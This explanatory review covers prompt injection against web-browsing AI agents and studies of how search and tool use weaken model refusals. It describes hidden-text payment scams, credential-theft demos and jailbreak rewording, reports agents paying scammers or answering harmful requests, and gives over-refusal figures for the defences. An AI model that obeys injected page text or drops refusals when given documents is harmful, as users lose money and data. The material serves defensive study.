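In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the press covered in July 2026, the security company Zscaler reports finding a site that posed as documentation for a Python software library, with keywords chosen to raise its search ranking. The site used text that browsers do not display to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 developer license to fix an error, which they could pay for by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced the site to an account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site.

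The researchers built their own agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it against the site in a sandbox with no real money. Four of 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that had to ask its user before paying might have done better, but the test did not include one.

There is no evidence that any agent outside the sandbox paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that the payments may come from earlier scams. However, agents could have paid by card, which would not appear in the wallet. Even a wallet payment of the right size could have come from a human developer, since the site showed them the same demand. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker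 suspects that small sums of $1 to $5 are meant to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they also had the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake page. A search agent that finds the official site first would therefore be much less likely to accept the fake one.

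Zscaler wrote of "measurable real-world impact", although it had measured the impact in a sandbox. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident database with an AI-generated summary, went further and described the campaigns as "resulting in financial losses", but Zscaler documented no such loss. By contrast, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, attributed the payments to Zscaler's own tests. Incident counts based on database entries can therefore be unreliable unless the entries are checked against the original reports.

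### Criminal tools for sale

Criminals are also selling software that writes injections. *Notes from Underground*, published by the security company Proofpoint in July 2026, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with instructions for AI agents. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. Sellers were also planning to put such instructions into online advertisements, which would let an attacker reach a site's readers without controlling the site.

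These advertisements show that someone expects buyers, but not that the tools work. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and considers it debatable whether an agent would process the instruction in one sample PDF. It also writes that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation, with little exploitation observed in practice. That had not obviously changed by November, when Underhill (2026) noted in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation.

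### Demonstrations against named products

Researchers have found vulnerable products far more easily than hostile pages. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published one report a day on flaws in AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules among the tools he had covered by the middle of the month.

The demonstration closest to a search agent's ordinary work came in July 2026, when Ayush Paul built a web page that got Claude to reveal its user's name, home city and employer (Willison, 2026). Claude can draw on memories of earlier conversations. Anthropic restricts which web addresses Claude may visit, to make it harder for a page to extract private details through those visits, but Paul found a gap in the restriction. Anthropic has since closed the gap but paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally.

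LayerX, another security company, built a test page that led all six products it tested, five AI browsers and one browser extension, to copy login credentials from a code repository and hand them over. The credentials were in a file prepared for the test. The products' makers responded very differently from one another.

| Product | Maker | Reported to maker | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
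| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | Perplexity | October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou | Fellou | October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | October 2025 | None |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | October 2025 | None |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Anthropic | January 2026 | Attempted a fix, which failed |

Attacks on browsing agents can also come through emails, calendar invitations and other browser extensions. Calcalist reports that Zenity used an email to make Claude in Chrome share a user's Google Drive, and a calendar invitation to reach a password manager through Comet. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude's Chrome extension. Another installed extension could forge a user's click and make Claude read the user's email. This attack requires no hostile text, so it is not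 a prompt injection, although headlines tend to group the two.

A demonstration shows that an attack worked against one version of a product on the day of the test. The researcher chooses the page, makes sure the agent opens it, and can keep trying until something works. The security companies sell protection against these attacks, so they have a reason to publicize successful ones. However, OpenAI's fix and Anthropic's attempted fix suggest that both AI companies took the LayerX finding seriously.

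### What is known of harm to users

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (August 2026) reports that AI tools installed suspicious code inside company networks. This is the closest any of these reports comes to a real-world effect, though the pages involved may have had no attacker behind them. Researchers traced the danger to files that websites publish to guide AI readers. On 120 domains, these files contained references that nobody had claimed, so a criminal could claim one and supply malware under a name the site appeared to recommend. The installations were real, but the article describes malware only as something agents could install this way.

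The lack of identified victims is only weak evidence that there are none. Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues concealed thousands of successful attacks, so the agents' final answers showed no sign of them. A user hit by such an attack would see nothing to report, and might not notice a $3 charge either. It is also plausible that real attacks are rare. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have little incentive to switch to attacking AI agents while deceiving people directly still works so well, and expects more of them to try as companies deploy more agents worth attacking.

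## Harmful requests refused in chat and answered with search

In the attacks described so far, an outsider wrote text that the agent then read. A user can also seek harmful information from pages that contain no attack. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to track someone's location without their consent. A model without search refuses, but the same model with search may retrieve court cases on the subject and produce an informative but unsafe summary.

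### The same model and request, with and without search

To isolate the effect of search, researchers give one model the same harmful requests twice, once with search and once without, and grade both sets of answers in the same way. If H is the harmful-output rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged unsafe, then:

Effect of search = H(with search) − H(without search)

Some models give many unsafe answers even without search, so measuring the effect of search requires subtracting the plain model's rate of unsafe answers from the search agent's. If the agent answers 40% of harmful requests unsafely and the plain model answers 38% unsafely, search has added only two percentage points.

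Even in this comparison, adding search gives the model documents, a longer input and different instructions, such as to base its answer on the documents. Any of these could weaken its refusals.

Some studies report only how often a model refuses, not how often it gives a harmful answer. The two rates do not add up to 100%, because a model can also misunderstand the request or give a vague, harmless reply. A large fall in refusals can therefore come with a much smaller rise in harmful answers.

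### Safe documents, unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question once from its own knowledge and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A separate model, trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers.

Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers when given documents. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe answers covered 7 of the study's 16 risk categories without documents and all 16 with them.

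Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so An and colleagues checked whether the retrieved paragraphs could explain the harmful answers. They had two models classify the paragraphs and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, and most of those were about malware.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
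|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

*Share of answers judged unsafe.*

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time with unsafe documents and 7.9% of the time with safe ones. But only 5.3% of cases involved unsafe documents, so cases with safe documents contributed 7.5 points of the overall rate of about 9.2%. A model that almost never gave unsafe answers on its own therefore gave them fairly often even when the documents contained nothing unsafe.

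The researchers read a sample of these answers. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a text on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In others, it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

The questions that retrieved unsafe documents were not a random sample, and models may answer malware questions more readily whatever they retrieve, so part of the gap between the last two columns may come from the questions rather than the documents. Some unsafe paragraphs may also have counted as safe, because two models had to agree that a paragraph was unsafe.

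Not every model became less safe with documents. Zephyr, whose developers had removed its safety training, was already so unsafe that documents made little difference. Google's Gemma-7B seemed to improve slightly with safe documents, but only because it was bad at using them. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, compared with less than 5% for every other model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates of unsafe answers with documents and was also the best at answering harmless questions from them, so its low rates were not due to trouble using documents.

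In a later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) skipped the search step and chose the documents themselves. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document that contained the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and random documents on safe topics.

All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the answer, and the fewest when the documents were random. A longer prompt alone therefore does not seem to weaken refusals. But the rate with random documents may be low partly because the models looked for the answer and didn't find it, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser do not count as genuine safety.

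The results for documents on the same topic are most relevant to An and colleagues' finding, and they were mixed. Qwen-2.5-7B gave more unsafe answers with these documents than without any, and Phi-4 gave slightly more. Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave unsafe answers at about the same rate or less often. Safe documents can therefore make a safe model unsafe, but they don't do so reliably.

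Real web pages had a stronger effect. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, collected 1,405 unmodified pages related to 320 harmful acts and rated each page from strongly opposed to the act to openly helpful. They tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Even pages that opposed the act, such as those with warnings and counterarguments, increased harmful compliance by an average of 25% over the same models without retrieval. The user told the agent which page to open and asked it to answer from that page, so this instruction may also have contributed to the increase.

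### Fewer refusals

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let the model decide whether to search. They tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with either Wikipedia or the live web as the search source. Two of their four benchmarks measure social bias. The other two contain harmful requests. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, and SafeArena has 250 harmful tasks, such as spreading misinformation or harassing someone.

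The researchers also tried a safety prompt that told the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a query, and to check its answer for problems before giving it. The table shows refusal rates for one of their two web agents.

| Model | XSTest: no search | XSTest: web search | XSTest: with safety prompt | SafeArena: no search | SafeArena: web search | SafeArena: with safety prompt |
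|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 55% | 77% | 90% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 88% | 87% | 82% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 78% | 93% | 88% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 79% | 78% | 86% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 89% | 94% | 75% | 57% | 73% |

Every model refused less often with search. The average refusal rate fell from 97% to 78% on XSTest and from 84% to 61% on SafeArena. The safety prompt restored about 40% of the lost refusals on average on each benchmark, though GPT-4o-mini recovered most of its lost refusals and Mistral recovered none.

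Harm did not always rise in proportion to the drop in refusals. A judging model also scored each answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe). With web search, Llama's refusal rate on XSTest fell by 10 percentage points, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88, so many of its new answers must have been harmless. Scores fell further on SafeArena, for instance from 4.59 to 4.06 for GPT-4o-mini.

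The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than models deliberately stripped of their refusals. Yu and colleagues tested these stripped models without search. Some of the search agents refused less often than the stripped models on the bias questions, but on both sets of harmful requests the stripped models had the lowest refusal rates in the main experiment. The exception was a Llama agent in an additional test, which used an embedding model to find Wikipedia passages and refused less often than the stripped Llama (68% against 78% on XSTest, and 36% against 54% on SafeArena).

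A single Wikipedia document caused most of the drop in refusals. When the researchers let a Llama agent search four times and retrieve ten documents each time, its refusals fell only slightly further. An and colleagues saw a clearer increase in unsafe answers as they added documents, but also found that one document could change a model's behavior substantially. Better search results didn't make the problem worse, and search had no significant effect on the safety of answers to 250 harmless prompts.

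*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes how researchers led deep research agents to write detailed reports on requests that the underlying models refuse in chat. Luo and colleagues confirm this in their survey.

### Always adding documents or letting the model choose

Zhan and colleagues compared models answering alone, models with a fixed search step that always added documents to their input, and agents that could search up to three times or not at all. They also trained two of the agents to answer factual questions more accurately, using about 79,000 questions and a reward that did not account for safety.

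The table gives harmful-output rates on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Model | No search | Documents always added | Search agent | Agent trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | not tested |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | not tested |

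Turning Qwen-2.5-7B into an agent nearly doubled the rate, and always adding documents more than tripled it. The four arrangements had the same order of harmfulness on a second set of 919 harmful requests, with rates of 16.2%, 44.3%, 29.1% and 32.4%.

Always adding documents is usually worse because the model cannot decline to search. An agent's harmful-output rate is an average over the requests on which it searches and those on which it doesn't:

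H(agent) = P(no search) × H(no search) + P(search) × H(search)

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of requests when it doesn't search and 50% when it does. If it searches half the time, its overall rate is 30%. With a fixed search step, it always searches, so the rate rises to 50%. The fixed step also uses the harmful request itself as the query, whereas an agent can write a safer one, perhaps about the relevant law.

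Letting a model choose whether to search doesn't always help. The Mistral model did about equally badly in both setups on StrongREJECT, and on the larger set it did worse as an agent (12.7%) than with documents always added (9.9%). Its rate on StrongREJECT rose almost sixfold when it became an agent, the largest relative increase of the four models, but the rate started close to zero and rose only about nine points.

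Training for accuracy alone increased the harm further in the agents shown in the table. The 7B agent searched more often after this training, and more of its queries were unsafe. But the result depended on the training algorithm. When Zhan and colleagues trained the same agent for accuracy with a different algorithm, its rate on StrongREJECT fell from 27.3% before any training to 20.0%.

The researchers sorted the agents' answers by whether the agent had made no search queries, only safe ones, or at least one unsafe one. On both sets of plain harmful requests, answers given without a search had the lowest rate of harmful output, and those given after an unsafe query had the highest. Across all the agents, searching, especially with unsafe queries, correlated with harmful answers (r = 0.75, p = 0.01).

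This strong correlation does not prove that the unsafe query causes the harmful answer, because a model that has already begun to comply with a request will probably write both. Skipping the unsafe searches lowered the accuracy-trained 7B agent's rate only from 36.3% to 31.1%, which fits this explanation.

### Where search adds little harm

Qwen-2.5-14B is an exception in Zhan and colleagues' results. Its rate as an agent was 7.9% on StrongREJECT, compared with 8.8% without search, and 11.8% on the larger set, compared with 10.5%. Differences this small are within the normal variation between runs. Documents did affect the model, since its rate on StrongREJECT rose to 17.3% when the software always added them. As an agent, it may have searched less often for harmful requests, or written safer queries.

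A larger model may cope better with search in general. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3 with Wikipedia and emphasized that search reduced refusals at every size. Their figures also show that the loss shrank as the models grew:

| Gemma 3 model | Refusals lost on XSTest | Refusals lost on SafeArena |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31 points | 58 points |
| 4B | 21 points | 31 points |
| 12B | 12 points | 35 points |
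| 27B | 6 points | 21 points |

Search also adds few unsafe answers when a request already gets past the model's refusals. Zhan and colleagues included 500 prompts from WildTeaming, a collection that uses jailbreak techniques such as role-play. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 81.7% of these unsafely without search, so search could add at most 18.3 points, and it answered 83.9% unsafely as a search agent. The Mistral model's rate fell slightly, from 56.3% to 54.9%. These rates don't measure how useful the unsafe answers are to an attacker.

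Retrieved documents can even make jailbreaks less effective. An and colleagues used automated methods to find text that would make Llama-3-8B comply with 50 requests it normally refused. The text worked well on the plain model, but most attempts failed once the model also received retrieved documents. Text tailored to a particular set of documents worked better, but it lost some of its effect when adding it to the request changed which documents were retrieved.

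### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these studies are small and open, and several are more than two years old. Researchers can run such models on their own computers, whereas testing a commercial model means sending it thousands of harmful requests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded commercial models because the questions in their study would have violated the providers' terms of service. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 is not representative of current commercial models, which have had more safety training and often have filters as well.

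Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) included four somewhat newer commercial models in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. In their English tests, each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a page that directly supported the harmful act. The model could stop the request either by not opening the page or by refusing to help after opening it.

| Model | Opened the page | Harmful answer after opening it | Both (approximate) |
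|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 44.4% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% | 21.4% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 46.7% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 73.5% | 29% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The two Claude models had similar overall rates for different reasons, which a test of final answers alone would not show. Haiku 4.5 usually declined to open the page, but when it did open it, it gave a harmful answer almost half the time. Sonnet 4 opened the page more than twice as often, but then usually gave a safe answer.

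These figures include no rate for the same models without search, so they can't be used to measure its effect. They also come from an unfavorable setting in which the user had already found a helpful page. Of the 296 requests, 80 concerned copyright, so an answer counted as harmful was not necessarily dangerous.

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, including a GPT-6 model, first alone and then inside five scaffolds built for scientific research. These scaffolds connect a model to databases and specialized software, so they add much more than web search. The researchers made each request three times and counted it as a success for the attacker if at least one answer was harmful.

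| Model | No scaffold | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

*Attack success rate when the user asked directly, without a jailbreak.*

DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's compliance rate from 2% to 72%, while STELLA did not change it. STELLA also improved GPT-5.2's accuracy on a science test from 62% to 76%, so a scaffold can make a model more capable without making it less safe. No scaffold increased GPT-6 Luna's compliance rate. The two-point decreases each represent one request out of 50, so they may well be chance.

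GPT-6 Luna was less robust when an automated attacker kept rewording the request based on its answers. This attack succeeded on 2% of requests without a scaffold and on 8% to 30% with one. Against GPT-5.2, it succeeded on 56% of requests without a scaffold and on 36% to 76% with one.

Lee and colleagues also recorded explicit refusals, which in one case fell without a rise in harm. GPT-6 Luna refused 46.0% of the direct requests on its own and 8.7% inside DrugAgent, but its average rate of harmful answers was under 3% in both settings. So more than 88% of its answers inside DrugAgent were neither explicit refusals nor judged harmful. The researchers suggest that an answer can be harmless only because the agent failed at the chemistry. If that was true of some of these answers, a more capable model might not be as safe in the same scaffold.

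The study does not establish that search was responsible for any of these changes. When the researchers switched off Biomni's tools and repeated the automated attack, the success rate rose from 56% to 60% for GPT-5.5 and fell from 28% to 22% for GPT-6 Luna. Without the scaffold, the rate was 2% for both models. Something else in the scaffold, such as its instructions or repeated calls to the model, must account for most of the increase over 2%.

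## Why search and tools weaken refusals, and what restores them

Researchers have proposed three reasons why a model that refuses a request in chat may answer it when given search. Retrieved text may lead the model to summarize its sources instead of judging the request. The tool specification may weaken refusal before the model retrieves anything. Training a model to search accurately may also teach it to write queries that repeat even harmful requests. Each explanation is supported by evidence and has a corresponding fix that reduced harm in tests, mostly on small models.

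### Retrieved text

Zhan and colleagues suggest that an agent may begin a search with a harmless aim, such as explaining the legal consequences of a crime. Once the retrieved pages add details of the crime to the model's input, the model may prioritize consistency with those pages over its original aim.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) gives a similar explanation for models that examine images with tools. As tool results accumulate, the harmful intent of the original request becomes less prominent, and the model focuses on reporting those results. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer restored some refusals.

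Documents can also change why a model refuses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser quote two answers by Phi-4 to a question about a method of causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, the model refused because the request promoted harm. With random documents about gardening, it refused because the documents did not mention the subject, a reason that would no longer apply if someone supplied a document that did.

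But summarizing sources can't be the whole explanation, because the harmful details often don't come from the sources. In one of Nawal and colleagues' cases, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when given no web page, but wrote a detailed one after reading a page for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and incident reporting. When the researchers masked the words specific to the subject, the model refused again, although the page kept its cautious tone. Pages on unrelated subjects did not increase harm. Nawal and colleagues conclude that a relevant page activates what the model already knows about the subject.

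Qwen-2.5-7B behaved similarly in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent and given documents that covered the subject but not the answer, it wrote that the information was missing, then listed the steps anyway. With random documents, it stopped after writing that the information was missing. Most other models in that study did not do this, so the effect depends on the model. It is also weaker in some commercial models. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, pages that opposed the harmful act raised the average harm score of open models by 0.45 on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), but raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1. The scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61, closer to the increase for open models.

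### Rewarding safe searches and useful answers

To restore refusals, Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. They mixed the factual questions from their accuracy-only training with 12,204 harmful prompts and rewarded responses to the two kinds differently.

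For a factual question, the agent earned 1 point if its answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. For a harmful prompt, another model judged both the answer and each search query, and the reward was

R = 0.5 × [A + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9 v₂ + 0.81 v₃)]

A is the score for the answer. It is −1.5 if the answer is unsafe. If the answer is safe, A is its helpfulness rating, from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer that stays within the rules. The terms v₁, v₂ and v₃ score up to three queries. A safe query counts +1, an unsafe one −3.5, and a query the agent never made counts 0. The factors 0.9 and 0.81 give later queries slightly less weight. (Badly formatted answers lose a further 0.1 and cannot earn a positive score.)

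Suppose a user asks how to track someone's location without their consent. A refusal with no search earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the agent searches for the law on stalking and writes a safe answer with a helpfulness rating of 3, it earns 0.5 × (3 + 0.01) = 1.505. An unsafe query followed by an unsafe answer earns 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.035), or about −0.77. The agent therefore earns the most by finding a safe, helpful answer, and it still earns more by refusing than by giving a harmful one.

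The table compares five versions of the Qwen-2.5-7B agent. The first learned only from factual questions, the second used the full reward, and the other three left out parts of it.

| | Accuracy only | Full reward | No query score | No helpfulness rating | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | 36.3% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Helpfulness of the safe answers (1 to 4) | 2.24 | 2.65 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.61 |
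| Harmful requests on which the agent searched | 68.6% | 4.9% | 27.9% | 19.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.7% | 54.5% | 54.6% |

The full reward cut harmful answers from 36.3% to 0.2% with no loss of accuracy on factual questions. The version with neither extra was just as safe but less useful, because it had mostly learned to refuse. The query score made a clear difference even though the penalty for a single unsafe query is less than 0.02 points. This may be because the training attaches the score to the query itself, so the model gets feedback on the search as well as the answer.

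The training seems to have strengthened refusal in general and taught the agent when not to search. Afterward, the agent searched on only 4.9% of the harmful requests and gave harmful answers to 0.2%. The original model gave harmful answers to 14.3% of these requests without searching, so the trained agent must also have become safer when it doesn't search. Because it rarely had documents to handle, these results do not show that it learned to handle them safely.

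The size of the improvement also depends on which model grades the answers. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to judge answers both for the training reward and for the main results, so the agent may have learned that judge's standards. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 40.6% to 5.9%. On the prompts with jailbreak techniques, it fell from 91.5% to 15.7%, compared with a final rate of 1.9% under GPT-OSS-20B. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with human graders more often than GPT-OSS-20B did (94.3% against 89.1%), so the smaller improvement is probably the better estimate. The training also worked less well on the 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the StrongREJECT requests and 48.9% of the jailbreak prompts.

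The agent trained with the full reward also refused more harmless requests. On 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but are not, it refused 12.1%, compared with 1.0% for the agent trained only for accuracy. Without the helpfulness rating in the reward, it refused 27.3%.

Two simpler repairs, removing unsafe documents from the search results and skipping unsafe queries, did little. Removing documents lowered the accuracy-trained agent's harmful answers only from 36.3% to 35.2%, and skipping queries helped only slightly more. Such filtering doesn't make the model more likely to refuse, and the model can still write a harmful answer from safe documents or from memory. Unsafe pages are also hard to recognize. When Nawal and colleagues ran their pages through Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly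 helped with the harmful act. Replacing pages with summaries still left the average harm score 0.58 points above the score with no page, presumably because a summary keeps the subject.

### Tool specifications and the refusal direction

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause that acts before the model searches. They compared a model's internal states when it received the same request in chat and as an agent.

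As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each of its layers. Researchers can record the hidden state at the end of many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result, r, is called the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had reported in 2024 that adding this direction to a chat model's hidden states made it refuse harmless requests, while removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. For a new request with hidden state h, the refusal score is

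s = (h · r) / ‖r‖

which measures how far h lies in the direction of r. A high score means that the hidden state resembles those that harmful requests usually produce.

Pan and colleagues measured how well the score distinguishes the two kinds of request by calculating the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. This probability, called separation here, is 1 if the score is always higher for harmful requests and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing.

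They took 400 harmful requests to agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 change each one just enough to make it harmless. They used 70% of the pairs to calculate the refusal direction and the rest to test it. In chat, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests. When its input included an agent's role, instructions and tool specifications, it refused 3%, and the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell from 0.927 to 0.740.

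The researchers then added the parts of the agent's input one at a time. A description of the agent's role hardly changed the separation, instructions on using tools lowered it a little, and the tool specifications lowered it most. Input length was not the main reason for the drop, because a chat prompt padded to about the same length still gave a separation of 0.916 for Llama.

Tool specifications are normally written in JSON, a structured format with brackets, field names and data types. To test whether the format or the content mattered, Pan and colleagues varied each separately. In one version, they rewrote the specification as plain text that still named the tool and explained what it did. In another, they kept the structure but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones.

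| Input | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Agent's role and instructions, no specifications | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With structured specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| With the same specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| With structured specifications in invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

*Separation of harmful from harmless requests.*

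With plain-text specifications, Llama's separation rose back to 0.885, almost the same as with no specifications. It stayed low when the structured format contained invented words. The format therefore caused most of the drop, and the model's knowledge of what the tools could do contributed little. Pan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the format itself may prompt the model to act because training on tool use repeatedly pairs it with taking action.

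The researchers tested whether the internal change affects behavior. They calculated the average difference in Llama's hidden states between structured and plain-text specifications, then subtracted it while the model worked on harmful requests in the structured format. At a moderate strength, refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable. The moderate result is good evidence that the change contributes to unsafe tool calls, though the researchers do not report the effect of subtracting a random direction of the same size.

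### SafeKeep

Pan and colleagues' repair, SafeKeep, requires no training. Before the agent acts, its own model reads the request, along with the tool specifications in plain text, and gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If the answer is no, the request goes to the ordinary agent, which uses its usual structured specifications. If the answer is yes, the software blocks the tools and starts the model's reply with a short refusal, which the model completes.

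An extra safety check might help regardless of format, so the researchers also tested SafeJudge, which works the same way but keeps the structured specifications during the check. The table shows how often each system refused when given 176 harmful requests from AgentHarm, a set of tasks for agents with tools.

| Model | No safeguard | SafeJudge | SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
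| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

On average, SafeKeep raised refusals from 23.8% to 70.6%. Nearly all of the improvement for Llama came from the format change, while most of Gemini's came from the separate check. GPT-5.4-mini refused more harmful requests with SafeJudge than with SafeKeep, but it handled fewer requests correctly overall (61.6% against 72.2%) because it also refused many harmless ones.

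SafeKeep has a similar cost, though a smaller one. Pan and colleagues report accuracy over equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If a correct response to a harmful request is a refusal, accuracy is the average of the refusal rate and the success rate on harmless requests, so

success on harmless requests = 2 × accuracy − refusal rate

For Llama, this gives 2 × 52.2 − 5.0 = 99.4% with no safeguard and 2 × 79.3 − 72.2 = 86.4% with SafeKeep. The same calculation gives 94% for Qwen and 87% for the two commercial models. SafeKeep preserves most of the agents' usefulness, but three of the four models mishandle about one harmless request in eight. These harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower.

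SafeKeep also reduced the average success rate of indirect prompt injections from 25.6% to 2.5%. GPT-5.4-mini did not contribute to this drop, because no injections had worked on it even without SafeKeep.

### Does the model still recognize harm?

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested eight open models with up to 70 billion parameters on AgentHarm requests. It separated the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being told to use it.

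| Model | Chat | Tools visible, model told to reply in prose | Model told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

*Share of harmful requests refused.*

All eight models refused less often as soon as they could see the specifications, even though they had instructions to reply in ordinary prose. This step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop in refusals. Giving a model an agent's instructions without tools made no consistent difference.

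Unlike Pan and colleagues, Rodríguez and colleagues found that a model with tools still registers internally that a request is harmful but needs a stronger signal before it refuses. In chat, models refused even requests that registered as only mildly harmful, but with tools they tended to refuse only those that registered as very harmful.

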